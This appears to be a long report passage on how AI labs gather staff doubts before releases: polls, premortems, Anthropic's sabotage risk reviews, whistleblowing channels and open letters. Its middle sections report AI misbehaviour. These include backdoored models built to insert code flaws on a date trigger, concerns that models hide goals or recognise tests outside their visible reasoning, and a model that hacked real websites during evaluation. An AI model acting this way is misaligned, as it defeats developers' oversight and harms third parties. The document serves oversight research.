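The same two questions can also help a company decide which answer to believe. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be outnumbered, because they could see why others would make the mistake. So more people said no than the group had predicted. The method picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, even if only a minority gives it.

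Across 490 questions with known answers, this rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The study's questions about art prices most resemble the problem of a dangerous model. Expensive works are rare, so gallery professionals tend to guess low on unfamiliar ones. The average professional had a 30% chance of rating a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. This is because a majority vote counts everyone's shared assumption repeatedly. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

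In the invented poll on a delay, four of the 16 people (25%) said yes and the average prediction was 8.75%, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer. That suggests the four know something, but the evidence is weak because the gap amounts to fewer than three people. The gap would have disappeared if the four had argued openly for a delay, since everyone would then have predicted 25%. A doubter could also widen it by entering a dishonestly low prediction. The method can find only the answer that best fits the evidence the group has, and it's possible that nobody in the group has tested the model for the fault that matters.

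Even if the company doesn't use the formula, it should keep the question about colleagues. If staff predict that 9% want a delay and 25% actually do, doubt is more common than staff think. That gap directly measures pluralistic ignorance, and the question takes each person only a few seconds to answer.

### A second round and an imagined failure

So far the four have had no chance to tell the twelve what they saw. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets them do so without revealing who they are. An organiser collects estimates and the reasons for them, sends everyone a summary without names, and asks for new estimates. The process usually takes two or three rounds.

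Suppose the organiser in the invented company circulates all 16 numbers and a note about safeguards that weaken in long conversations. Ten of the twelve raise their estimates to 10%, two stay at 1%, and the four come down to 30% after reading about a filter they hadn't known about. The mean rises only from 10.75% to about 14%, but the median rises from 1% to 10%. If the organiser had sent back only the median of 1%, the four might have lowered their estimates just to fit in. Agreement in a later round is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Scientific American reports that some researchers have found crowds less accurate when members can communicate, presumably because they start making the same errors. The organiser should keep the first-round answers and show executives both sets.

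A premortem collects reasons rather than numbers. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends that a leader tell the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down why, and then they take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager. Because everyone has been asked to name flaws, doing so no longer looks disloyal. In one session, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops that military planners used in the field. The developers had a faster version that they had been reluctant to mention.

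The experiment usually cited for the premortem supports less than the method's advocates say. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it as certain rather than possible, according to Collins in *The premortem*. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein wrote that they had found imagining an event as having already happened increased people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

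Later studies give the premortem some support. Collins describes a 2016 experiment in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges rated their ideas for creativity and plausibility. Teams that held a premortem produced more good ideas than teams that brainstormed, and were better at spotting the problems that had surprised people in the real project the exercise was based on.

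Other experiments measured confidence in a plan, which is easier to change than the plan itself. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a cybersecurity plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. In larger experiments on sports predictions and health goals, Gandhi (2021) also found lower confidence, but people did no more to improve their results. Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident, so a poll should ask for the probability before asking anyone to imagine a failure.

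In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups. That is useful for a confidential poll, where staff can write their reasons alone and send them to the pollster instead of reading them out in front of their manager.

### When the poll changes the outcome

A poll is as hard to score as a betting market once executives act on the results. Suppose four employees each say there is a 40% chance that the safeguards will fail, and executives postpone the launch to repair them. The release the poll asked about never happens, so scoring the answers anyway would make the four look like bad forecasters. If the organisers cancelled the question instead, someone who believed the chance was 10% but answered 90% to force a delay would face no penalty. After a few years, the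 company's record would also consist mostly of releases that staff had not been worried about.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if a company always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule always gives forecasters an incentive to be honest. The possible remedies all have drawbacks.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional question | Ask about "this version, released on the 14th", and cancel the question if that doesn't happen | A warning that succeeds never counts |
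| Lottery | Follow the original plan in one case out of 20, whatever the poll says, and give those cases 20 times the weight | The company sometimes releases a model it believes is unsafe |
| Test of the postponed version | Ask what named testers will find in two weeks, and run the test either way | Testers' time, and a result that may not match real use |
| Truth serum | Score answers against other answers | No check on whether anyone was right |

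A lottery restores the incentive because every forecast has some chance of being tested against a real outcome. It might be tolerable for a fault like an irritating tone of voice, especially if the company limited the release to a small share of users, but it would be reckless for a fault that could injure people. Testing the postponed version is the most practical choice, since it checks the forecasts against evidence without exposing the public.

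Another problem with the invented question is that executives decide whether to withdraw a model, so they could make a pessimistic forecast wrong by leaving a faulty model in use. A better question would be whether a named reviewer outside the launch team will confirm a serious fault.

### A sample questionnaire

The form below is for a group of about 16. It begins by stating the model version, the planned release date and the protections in place, and defines a serious fault. Participants type any number from 0 to 100, including decimals, because METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey showed that executives can learn little from a box marked "<50%". An outside pollster collects the answers, which are identified by code.

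1. If the company releases this version on the planned date, what is the chance that the named reviewer will confirm a serious fault within 90 days?
2. If the named testers had two more weeks with this version, what is the chance that they would find a serious fault?
3. Should the company delay the release? What percentage of the other participants do you think will say yes?
4. What is your answer to question 1 based on: your own tests, results you have read in full, a summary, or conversations with colleagues?
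5. Imagine that the reviewer has confirmed a serious fault. What was it, and why did the tests miss it?
6. Do the people who decide on the release already know about the problem you described?

The second question covers doubts about the schedule, and the company can score the answers by giving the testers their two weeks even if the launch goes ahead. The last question identifies private doubts, which a forecast alone can't do.

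Before the poll opens, the executives sign a rule that sets out what the answers will trigger:

- If fewer than 13 of the 16 reply, the poll has failed, and nobody may cite it as reassurance.
- If anyone answers 20% or more to question 1, the reviewer investigates the reason given and replies in writing before the release.
- If three or more people answer 20% or more to question 1, the release waits while testers spend two weeks looking for the faults they described.
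- If a quarter or more of those who reply want a delay, an executive who goes ahead anyway has to explain why in writing to the board, which also receives every answer.
- If the pollster asks anyone to clarify an answer, the pollster asks everyone.

The third trigger counts people instead of using the mean, so that nobody can force a delay alone by writing 100%. If three people write 20% and the other thirteen write 1%, the mean is about 4.6%. At that risk, a two-week delay is worthwhile if a bad release would do more than about 22 times as much harm as the delay, and if the extra testing would prevent that harm. A company that disagrees with that ratio should choose another cutoff before it sees the answers.

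If the four people in the invented example had answered 40% on this form, the company would have to postpone its launch and spend two weeks testing long conversations, even though the median answer was 1%.

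## Internal reviewers at Anthropic: written criticism without a veto

Anthropic has also had a small team of employees write a long criticism of the company's own safety case. It published the first such criticism in 2025, in response to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but "not fully negligible".

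Anthropic published two reviews with the report on 28 October, too late to affect the release of Opus 4 in May. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote one for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR, the non-profit that later criticised the Opus 4.6 survey, wrote the other.

### What insiders and outsiders found

In a talk called *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader described the team as a "second line of defense" behind the staff who run the tests and build the safeguards. It reads their work and looks for flaws. The team also deliberately builds models that misbehave for its research. In one project, the models wrote security flaws into code whenever they were told it was the following year. Training them to be harmless did not remove this behavior, so people who do such research have good reason to distrust a reassuring test result.

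The team could read everything in the pilot report, including passages Anthropic removed from the public version. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. It disagreed with some of the report's framings but accepted its conclusion.

METR accepted the conclusion too. An early draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, METR listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. Two of the significant ones concerned whether the model could have learned to conceal bad goals, or to recognise a test, without mentioning either in its written reasoning. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research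 or poisoning training data.

The most important correction concerned Opus 4's written reasoning. The model can write out its thinking before it answers, and Anthropic partly relied on reading this text to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out instead of abandoning them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained Opus 4 this way. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that this might be wrong and rewrote parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only through METR's questions.

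A team with full access had apparently missed an error that outsiders found with a checklist. Employees who think they know how their company trains its models have little reason to ask, whereas METR knew it lacked that information. An internal team could use the same checklist, as long as someone has to look up each answer rather than give it from memory.

METR also tried to check the company's answers against what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and allowed METR to contact other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

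Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism, and they published without waiting for agreement. The reviews did change what the company intended to do, since Anthropic wrote that it had moved away from putting this kind of pressure on the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of newer models. But its software did not always carry out the new practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the most recent accident as a technical error that affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

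For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the Stress-Testing Team's review and answered more than two dozen questions. One answer revealed that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than Anthropic had reported. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but remained uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would expose a model that was hiding bad goals.

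METR based some of its confidence on the public's use of Opus 4.6 since the launch, as it did in its later review of the staff survey. Executives can't have that evidence when they decide whether to release a model, so a review before the launch would have had to rely on the weaker evidence that METR was criticising.

### The procedure since July 2026

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires Anthropic to ask staff for comprehensive feedback while preparing each risk report. The feedback covers weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and goes to the executives together with the report.

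| Step | Who acts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the risk report | Anthropic's own experts | None until approved |
| Criticise the draft | Staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Advisory; no duty to publish the comments |
| Approve the report and decide on development and deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Binding |
| Receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | For information, with one exception |
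| Review the report from outside | Reviewers whom the Trust has approved | Advisory; required only in some cases |
| Publish the report | Anthropic | Required, with every redaction disclosed |

The exception covers arguments about marginal risk, which is the danger a company's models add to what other companies' models already pose. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. A veto is sensible here because a company under competitive pressure will find it easy to believe the argument that "our rivals are doing it anyway". But the policy does not assign anyone outside management to judge whether the argument played a *major* role.

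An outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers get 30 days to comment, starting within a week of the board and the Trust receiving the report, so their criticism may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to get the criticism before the decision.

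Before Challenger's launch, objections stopped with middle managers. Sending the comments upwards with the report prevents this. The policy would do so more reliably if it required sending the comments word for word, since a summary can soften them. It also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Fewer employees can now check the whole report. Until July, Anthropic had to share the unredacted version with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it must share that version with at least 200 employees, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. It still expects employees who have read the full version to object if the public version is misleading. A larger group would be more likely to include an engineer who knows that a particular sentence is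 wrong.

The timetable limits how much the procedure can influence a release decision. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy calls for the round of staff feedback only for the periodic reports. If a model launches two months after the last report, a tester with doubts about it may not be asked about them until the next one.

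### A contested rating in August

The August 2026 risk report gives some evidence that internal disagreement can affect the outcome. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company said its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but cited uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), senior people inside the company had argued on both sides, and the more cautious side won. The higher rating did not by itself require any new protection.

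Outsiders learned of the dispute from a review by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. The company gave a copy of the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, noted the model's conflict of interest and called the section on misalignment largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an informative incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

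A model can read far more messages than a human reviewer, so it may find doubts that employees have mentioned to each other but not to executives. If employees come to expect this, some will stop writing their doubts down. The model was also assessing its own model family, which is a strange position for an auditor, though human employees review their own company too.

### Eleven months without filters

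The same report disclosed a failure that no reviewer had caught. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that read conversations with its models and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run at all on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers for training. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but for many of them used methods too weak to keep out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

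The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached the people who review suspicious traffic. After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

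The harm was therefore probably small, but the failure showed that the company's assessment had been wrong. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. It has since corrected that report's rating for biological and chemical weapons that already exist from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind seem more likely.

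No employee is publicly known to have doubted that the filters were running, and rud.is describes the gap as one the company had not noticed earlier. Someone wrote the flag and presumably knew what it did, and someone else may have known that the contractors' traffic was marked with it. Neither would have doubted the filters without connecting the two facts. The employees behind those 757 transcripts sent alarming biological questions through the same systems, and no filter stopped them. They may not have found this odd, because people who test a model often want its filters off.

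Asking for feedback on the February report would not have helped much, because reviewers can more easily question a claim in a draft than notice that the draft omits a platform with 50,000 users. A confidential poll would also have failed, because staff were sincerely confident in the filters.

Mowshowitz pointed to another disclosure of a problem that had gone unnoticed. A model under evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old tests.

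Checking facts works better than asking for opinions here. While preparing the pilot report, Bowman's team spent months interviewing hundreds of people to learn who would see a given kind of misbehaviour, whom they would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Bowman mentioned a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine routes to catastrophe. For the filters, someone could have listed every way a person outside the company can reach a model, sent a forbidden question through each and checked the logs to see whether it was blocked.

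### Internal audit

Banks and many other large companies have a department for this kind of check. Jonas Schuett, lead author of the 2023 survey of experts on safety practices, has proposed that AI companies adopt the same arrangement, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the teams that build and test the models and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk managers and similar specialists, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two do what management thinks they do, and reports to the board instead of the executives it is checking.

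Schuett argued that an internal audit team would give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give worried employees someone to approach. He accepted that it would add friction and would not be enough by itself.

Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team is a second line, and its leader calls it that, but the company's policy provides for less than a full third line. The company regularly reviews how it carries out the policy, and about once a year it pays an outside firm to check whether it has followed the main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". While the filters were off, such a firm could still have confirmed that staff had commented on the February report and that the right two executives had signed it.

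An auditor would need to know the software well enough to guess where a control might not apply. Banks have had decades to learn where money goes missing, but AI companies change their systems every few weeks, and an auditor who tested every route in January might miss one that opened in February. A daily automated test would be better at catching new routes, and the auditor would check that nobody has switched it off.

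### Advice or a veto

Anthropic's reviewers can criticise a case but can't block a model. The argument for giving them a veto is that companies tend to override advice when a deadline is close. OpenAI's executives launched the flattering version of GPT-4o after testers said it felt off. Anthropic has yielded to time pressure in milder ways. Bowman and colleagues cited the timeliness of the subject when they published before settling their disagreements with the reviewers. In August the company said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address two of the model's criticisms in more detail. In both cases Anthropic was publishing a document and would have lost little by waiting another week. The pressure to go ahead with a model launch would be much greater.

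A veto could also make the final decision worse, because executives may stop thinking about a risk once someone else has to approve it. When several people must sign off, each can assume that the others have checked carefully, and the space shuttle Challenger was launched despite a process with four levels of approval.

Giving reviewers a veto also gives executives a reason to pressure them. Morton Thiokol in effect had a veto over Challenger's launch, and it withdrew its objection the same evening it raised it, after NASA's managers disputed it. Executives have less reason to pressure an adviser they can overrule. In 2006, two NASA officials refused to approve a shuttle flight, and they could keep refusing partly because the administrator was free to launch anyway.

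A veto may also make reviewers less candid. A reviewer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the tests have missed something serious can say so in a memo. If the reviewer also has a veto, they must decide whether that 10% is enough to block the release. If they approve it, the memo becomes evidence that they let through a model they had doubts about, so they have a reason to leave the doubt out.

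Giving several people a veto can block many sound models. If five reviewers each wrongly object to one sound model in ten, and they err independently, together they will block 41% of sound models (1 − 0.9⁵). A company would not put up with that for long, and would probably appoint more agreeable reviewers or take the veto away.

A limited power to delay would avoid much of this. For example, the head of the Stress-Testing Team could postpone a release by two weeks, once per model, by writing down a specific fault to look for. Only the board could cancel the delay. Executives would have less reason to pressure someone who can delay a release by two weeks than someone who can block it, and the reviewer would only need to be confident that the fault was worth checking. Executives would still make the final decision, and they couldn't claim afterwards that the reviewers had made it for them.

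A company could weaken even a full veto by changing the rules for when it applies. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" an attacker to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in its August report that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reviewer whose veto depended on the old threshold might have had grounds to use it and would have lost those grounds. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to rewrite or get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks companies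 should make some real sacrifices to keep the rule.

### Sign-off at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks three other companies published in 2025 also kept final approval inside the company. Google DeepMind's came closest to a binding review. Once a model reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, the company could make it generally available only after a corporate governance body judged the written safety case adequate. The framework named internal councils that might do this review but let Google choose the appropriate one. Senior staff on such a council are less involved in the launch than the product team, but they still work for the company that wants to launch.

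At Meta, reviewers from several disciplines could examine the risk that remained after safeguards, and a leadership team then decided whether to approve the release, ask for more tests or require more protection. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement.

xAI planned to name a "risk owner" for each main area of danger, who would be responsible for reducing that risk. A named owner makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem, but the framework did not give the owner an explicit power to stop a release. The company also intended to survey its employees, though about the advances they expected in AI and its benchmark scores, not about whether a model was ready.

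## Reporting lines, outside surveys and open letters

A company that polls its staff, or asks them to criticise a draft, hears only from the people it chose, and only when it asks. A reporting line is open all year to anyone who notices a problem, but executives learn nothing from it until somebody uses it. Outsiders have also surveyed AI companies' staff, and some staff have signed open letters.

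### Anthropic's line for breaches of its policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who speak up, summarised them in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). According to the summary, staff and directors can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and outside research partners apparently can too. An employee who wants an investigation has to file a report, because an informal talk with a manager does not start one.

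Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. The officer knows the policy well and has the authority to correct a breach. But the officer also makes deployment decisions with the chief executive, so staff will sometimes be criticising a decision to someone who helped make it. Reports about the officer's conduct go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister. An outside director would be more independent. The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the officer to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, but left the officer to judge which cases were substantial.

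An employee could use the line to report, for example, that executives had relied heavily on an argument about rivals' models without the board approval that the policy requires. The line doesn't help an employee who believes a model is unsafe even though the company has followed its policy. An engineer who thought Anthropic was wrong to discount the five higher answers in its survey about Opus 4.6 would have had no breach to report, because the policy left that judgement to the company. A tester who thinks a week was too short for the tests has nothing to report either, unless the policy promised more time. Most private doubts about a release are probably of this kind, because a safety framework sets out who decides and which dangers to test for, while staff disagree about what the results mean.

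Anthropic has promised to monitor how well the line works and to have outsiders review it. AIWI wants companies to publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often staff face retaliation for reporting. The number of reports would be hard to interpret, like any count of complaints. The anonymous share would be more useful, because a rise could mean that staff were losing trust in their managers.

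### OpenAI's policy and the law

OpenAI, which first published its policy in October 2024, accepts a wider range of concerns. When it released a revised version, OpenAI (2026) explained that employees can raise issues about AI safety as well as about the law and company rules. Since April 2024 they have been able to do so anonymously, at any hour, through an "Integrity Line". A tester could therefore use it to object to a release that broke no rule.

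It is less clear who would act on the objection. Compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle possible violations of law or policy, and some issues go to the board's audit committee. OpenAI's statement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to deploy a model, or the board committee that oversees those decisions. A lawyer who receives a concern about a biology test needs a way to pass it, before the launch, to people who can judge it.

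The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, now requires large AI companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly summaries to their officers and directors, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Officers and directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not receive the summaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

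The reporting channel under SB 53 is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide which reading is correct. The law doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them as red-teamers and evaluators.

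Covered employees can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. The flattering version of GPT-4o would not have qualified on any of these grounds, however certain the testers were. An employee who puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at 2% can't easily tell whether that is "substantial", because the law sets no probability threshold.

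An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. Someone with a sincere but weakly supported doubt could therefore use the channel properly and still lack protection if managers found out who they were. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee who sues could win more.

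SB 53 may do more for doubters by requiring large companies to follow their own published safety frameworks and barring them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a breach to the authorities. If a system card described a biology test that nobody had run, a junior engineer could report it. But a company partly decides what its staff can report, because each time it removes a commitment from its framework, employees lose a possible ground for complaint.

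Reporting a danger that breaks no law may achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such a case.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, also protects family members, unlike SB 53. Spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, so an employee there may also fear for a partner's job. The EU's rules also centre on breaches, but the AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty is broad, so it might let staff report more of their doubts than they could in California.

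| Channel | Who may use it | What they may report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance line | Employees, directors, apparently research partners | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president |
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | Employees | Concerns about AI safety, the law or company policy | Compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams for possible violations |
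| Internal channel under SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The company, with quarterly summaries to officers and directors |

### Whether staff trust the lines

In July 2026 seven outside experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Three of the four indicators under governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's structure. Anthropic received a B for this category, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index recommended that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

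Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the index found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a doubt will probably care more about what happened to the last person who spoke up than about how the policy is worded.

Staff may not know the wording anyway. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one insider who knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". SB 53 should help with the first problem, since employers must send every employee a written notice each year and get an acknowledgement, so nobody has to reveal an interest by asking. The second is harder for any law to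 prevent, because an employee who gets duller projects after filing a report would struggle to prove why.

AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes reports of financial wrongdoing. In 75% of the SEC's successful cases in 2021, the person had first raised the matter inside the company. People who had done so also made up 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The two figures describe different groups, so they can't show how much more retaliation these people faced than those who went straight to the SEC. Some gap is to be expected, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. An anonymous line offers some of the same protection, though less in a small team, where managers can often guess who wrote a report.

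### What staff told outsiders

The company Gladstone AI interviewed AI researchers for the US State Department and collected complaints. CNN reported in March 2024 that Gladstone had also privately asked technical staff at AI companies for their personal estimates of the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and Gladstone called them informal and probably subject to significant bias.

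The people who gave these estimates may have been unusually worried. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes 13 months of conversations with government officials, cloud providers, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid a catastrophe. Researchers without such doubts had less reason to talk to Gladstone. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers described by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, without limiting it to a single year. Gladstone's contacts either were far more pessimistic or counted much smaller disasters as global and irreversible.

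No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but this is weak evidence about which estimate was better. Suppose someone had thought the figures of 4% and 20% equally likely to be right. A year without a catastrophe has a 96% chance under the first and an 80% chance under the second, so afterwards this person should still give the higher figure a 45% chance. The phrase "could lead to" also left unclear whether an incident in 2024 would count if its irreversible effects came years later.

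Executives could not have done much with the range because it did not link any estimate to a company or a model. OpenAI's leaders, for example, could not tell whether the person who said 20% worked for them. According to Perrigo, many technical staff also privately judged that security at many of the leading companies could not withstand a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. That finding was more useful, because a company can test its own security by hiring people to attack it.

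In 2026 AIWI opened its own survey to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks which concerns employees are aware of, what keeps them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. The core questions take five minutes and an optional second part takes ten. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. AIWI plans a report but has apparently not published results.

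Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering. Participants can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI says it does not record their IP addresses. To keep out impostors, it recruits through channels it trusts, asks questions that only an insider would be likely to answer correctly, and checks for odd patterns in how people move through the form. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but elsewhere it describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. The data may be harmless, but a nervous employee who reads both statements could reasonably decide not to take part.

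Even a good response to AIWI's survey would not show how common private doubts are, because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer. AIWI also doesn't compare companies. The answers could still help a company choose between remedies. For example, if most participants had never heard of their reporting line, the company should advertise it before redesigning it.

### The open letters

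In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI, according to the New York Post (2024), and six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. One signer, Daniel Ziegler, later co-wrote the internal review of Anthropic's first sabotage report.

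The letter's signers asked companies to drop agreements that bar criticism about risk, set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns, and support open criticism. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed, according to a summary by AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It had opened its Integrity Line two months earlier, but the signers wanted a way to alert regulators and the public too.

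SB 53 has since met part of their request, because companies can no longer forbid covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general or a federal authority. OpenAI has not met the last demand and still prohibits staff from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Within a week, Willison gave the total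 as 1,324.

A public list like this can correct pluralistic ignorance, in which worried people each think they are nearly alone. An Anthropic employee who feared the effects of automated research, but assumed that few colleagues did, could now see more than 500 of them on one page and assume that everyone else had seen it too. That makes the subject easier to raise in a meeting, because nobody has to be the first to admit the worry. A confidential poll whose results go only to executives can't have this effect.

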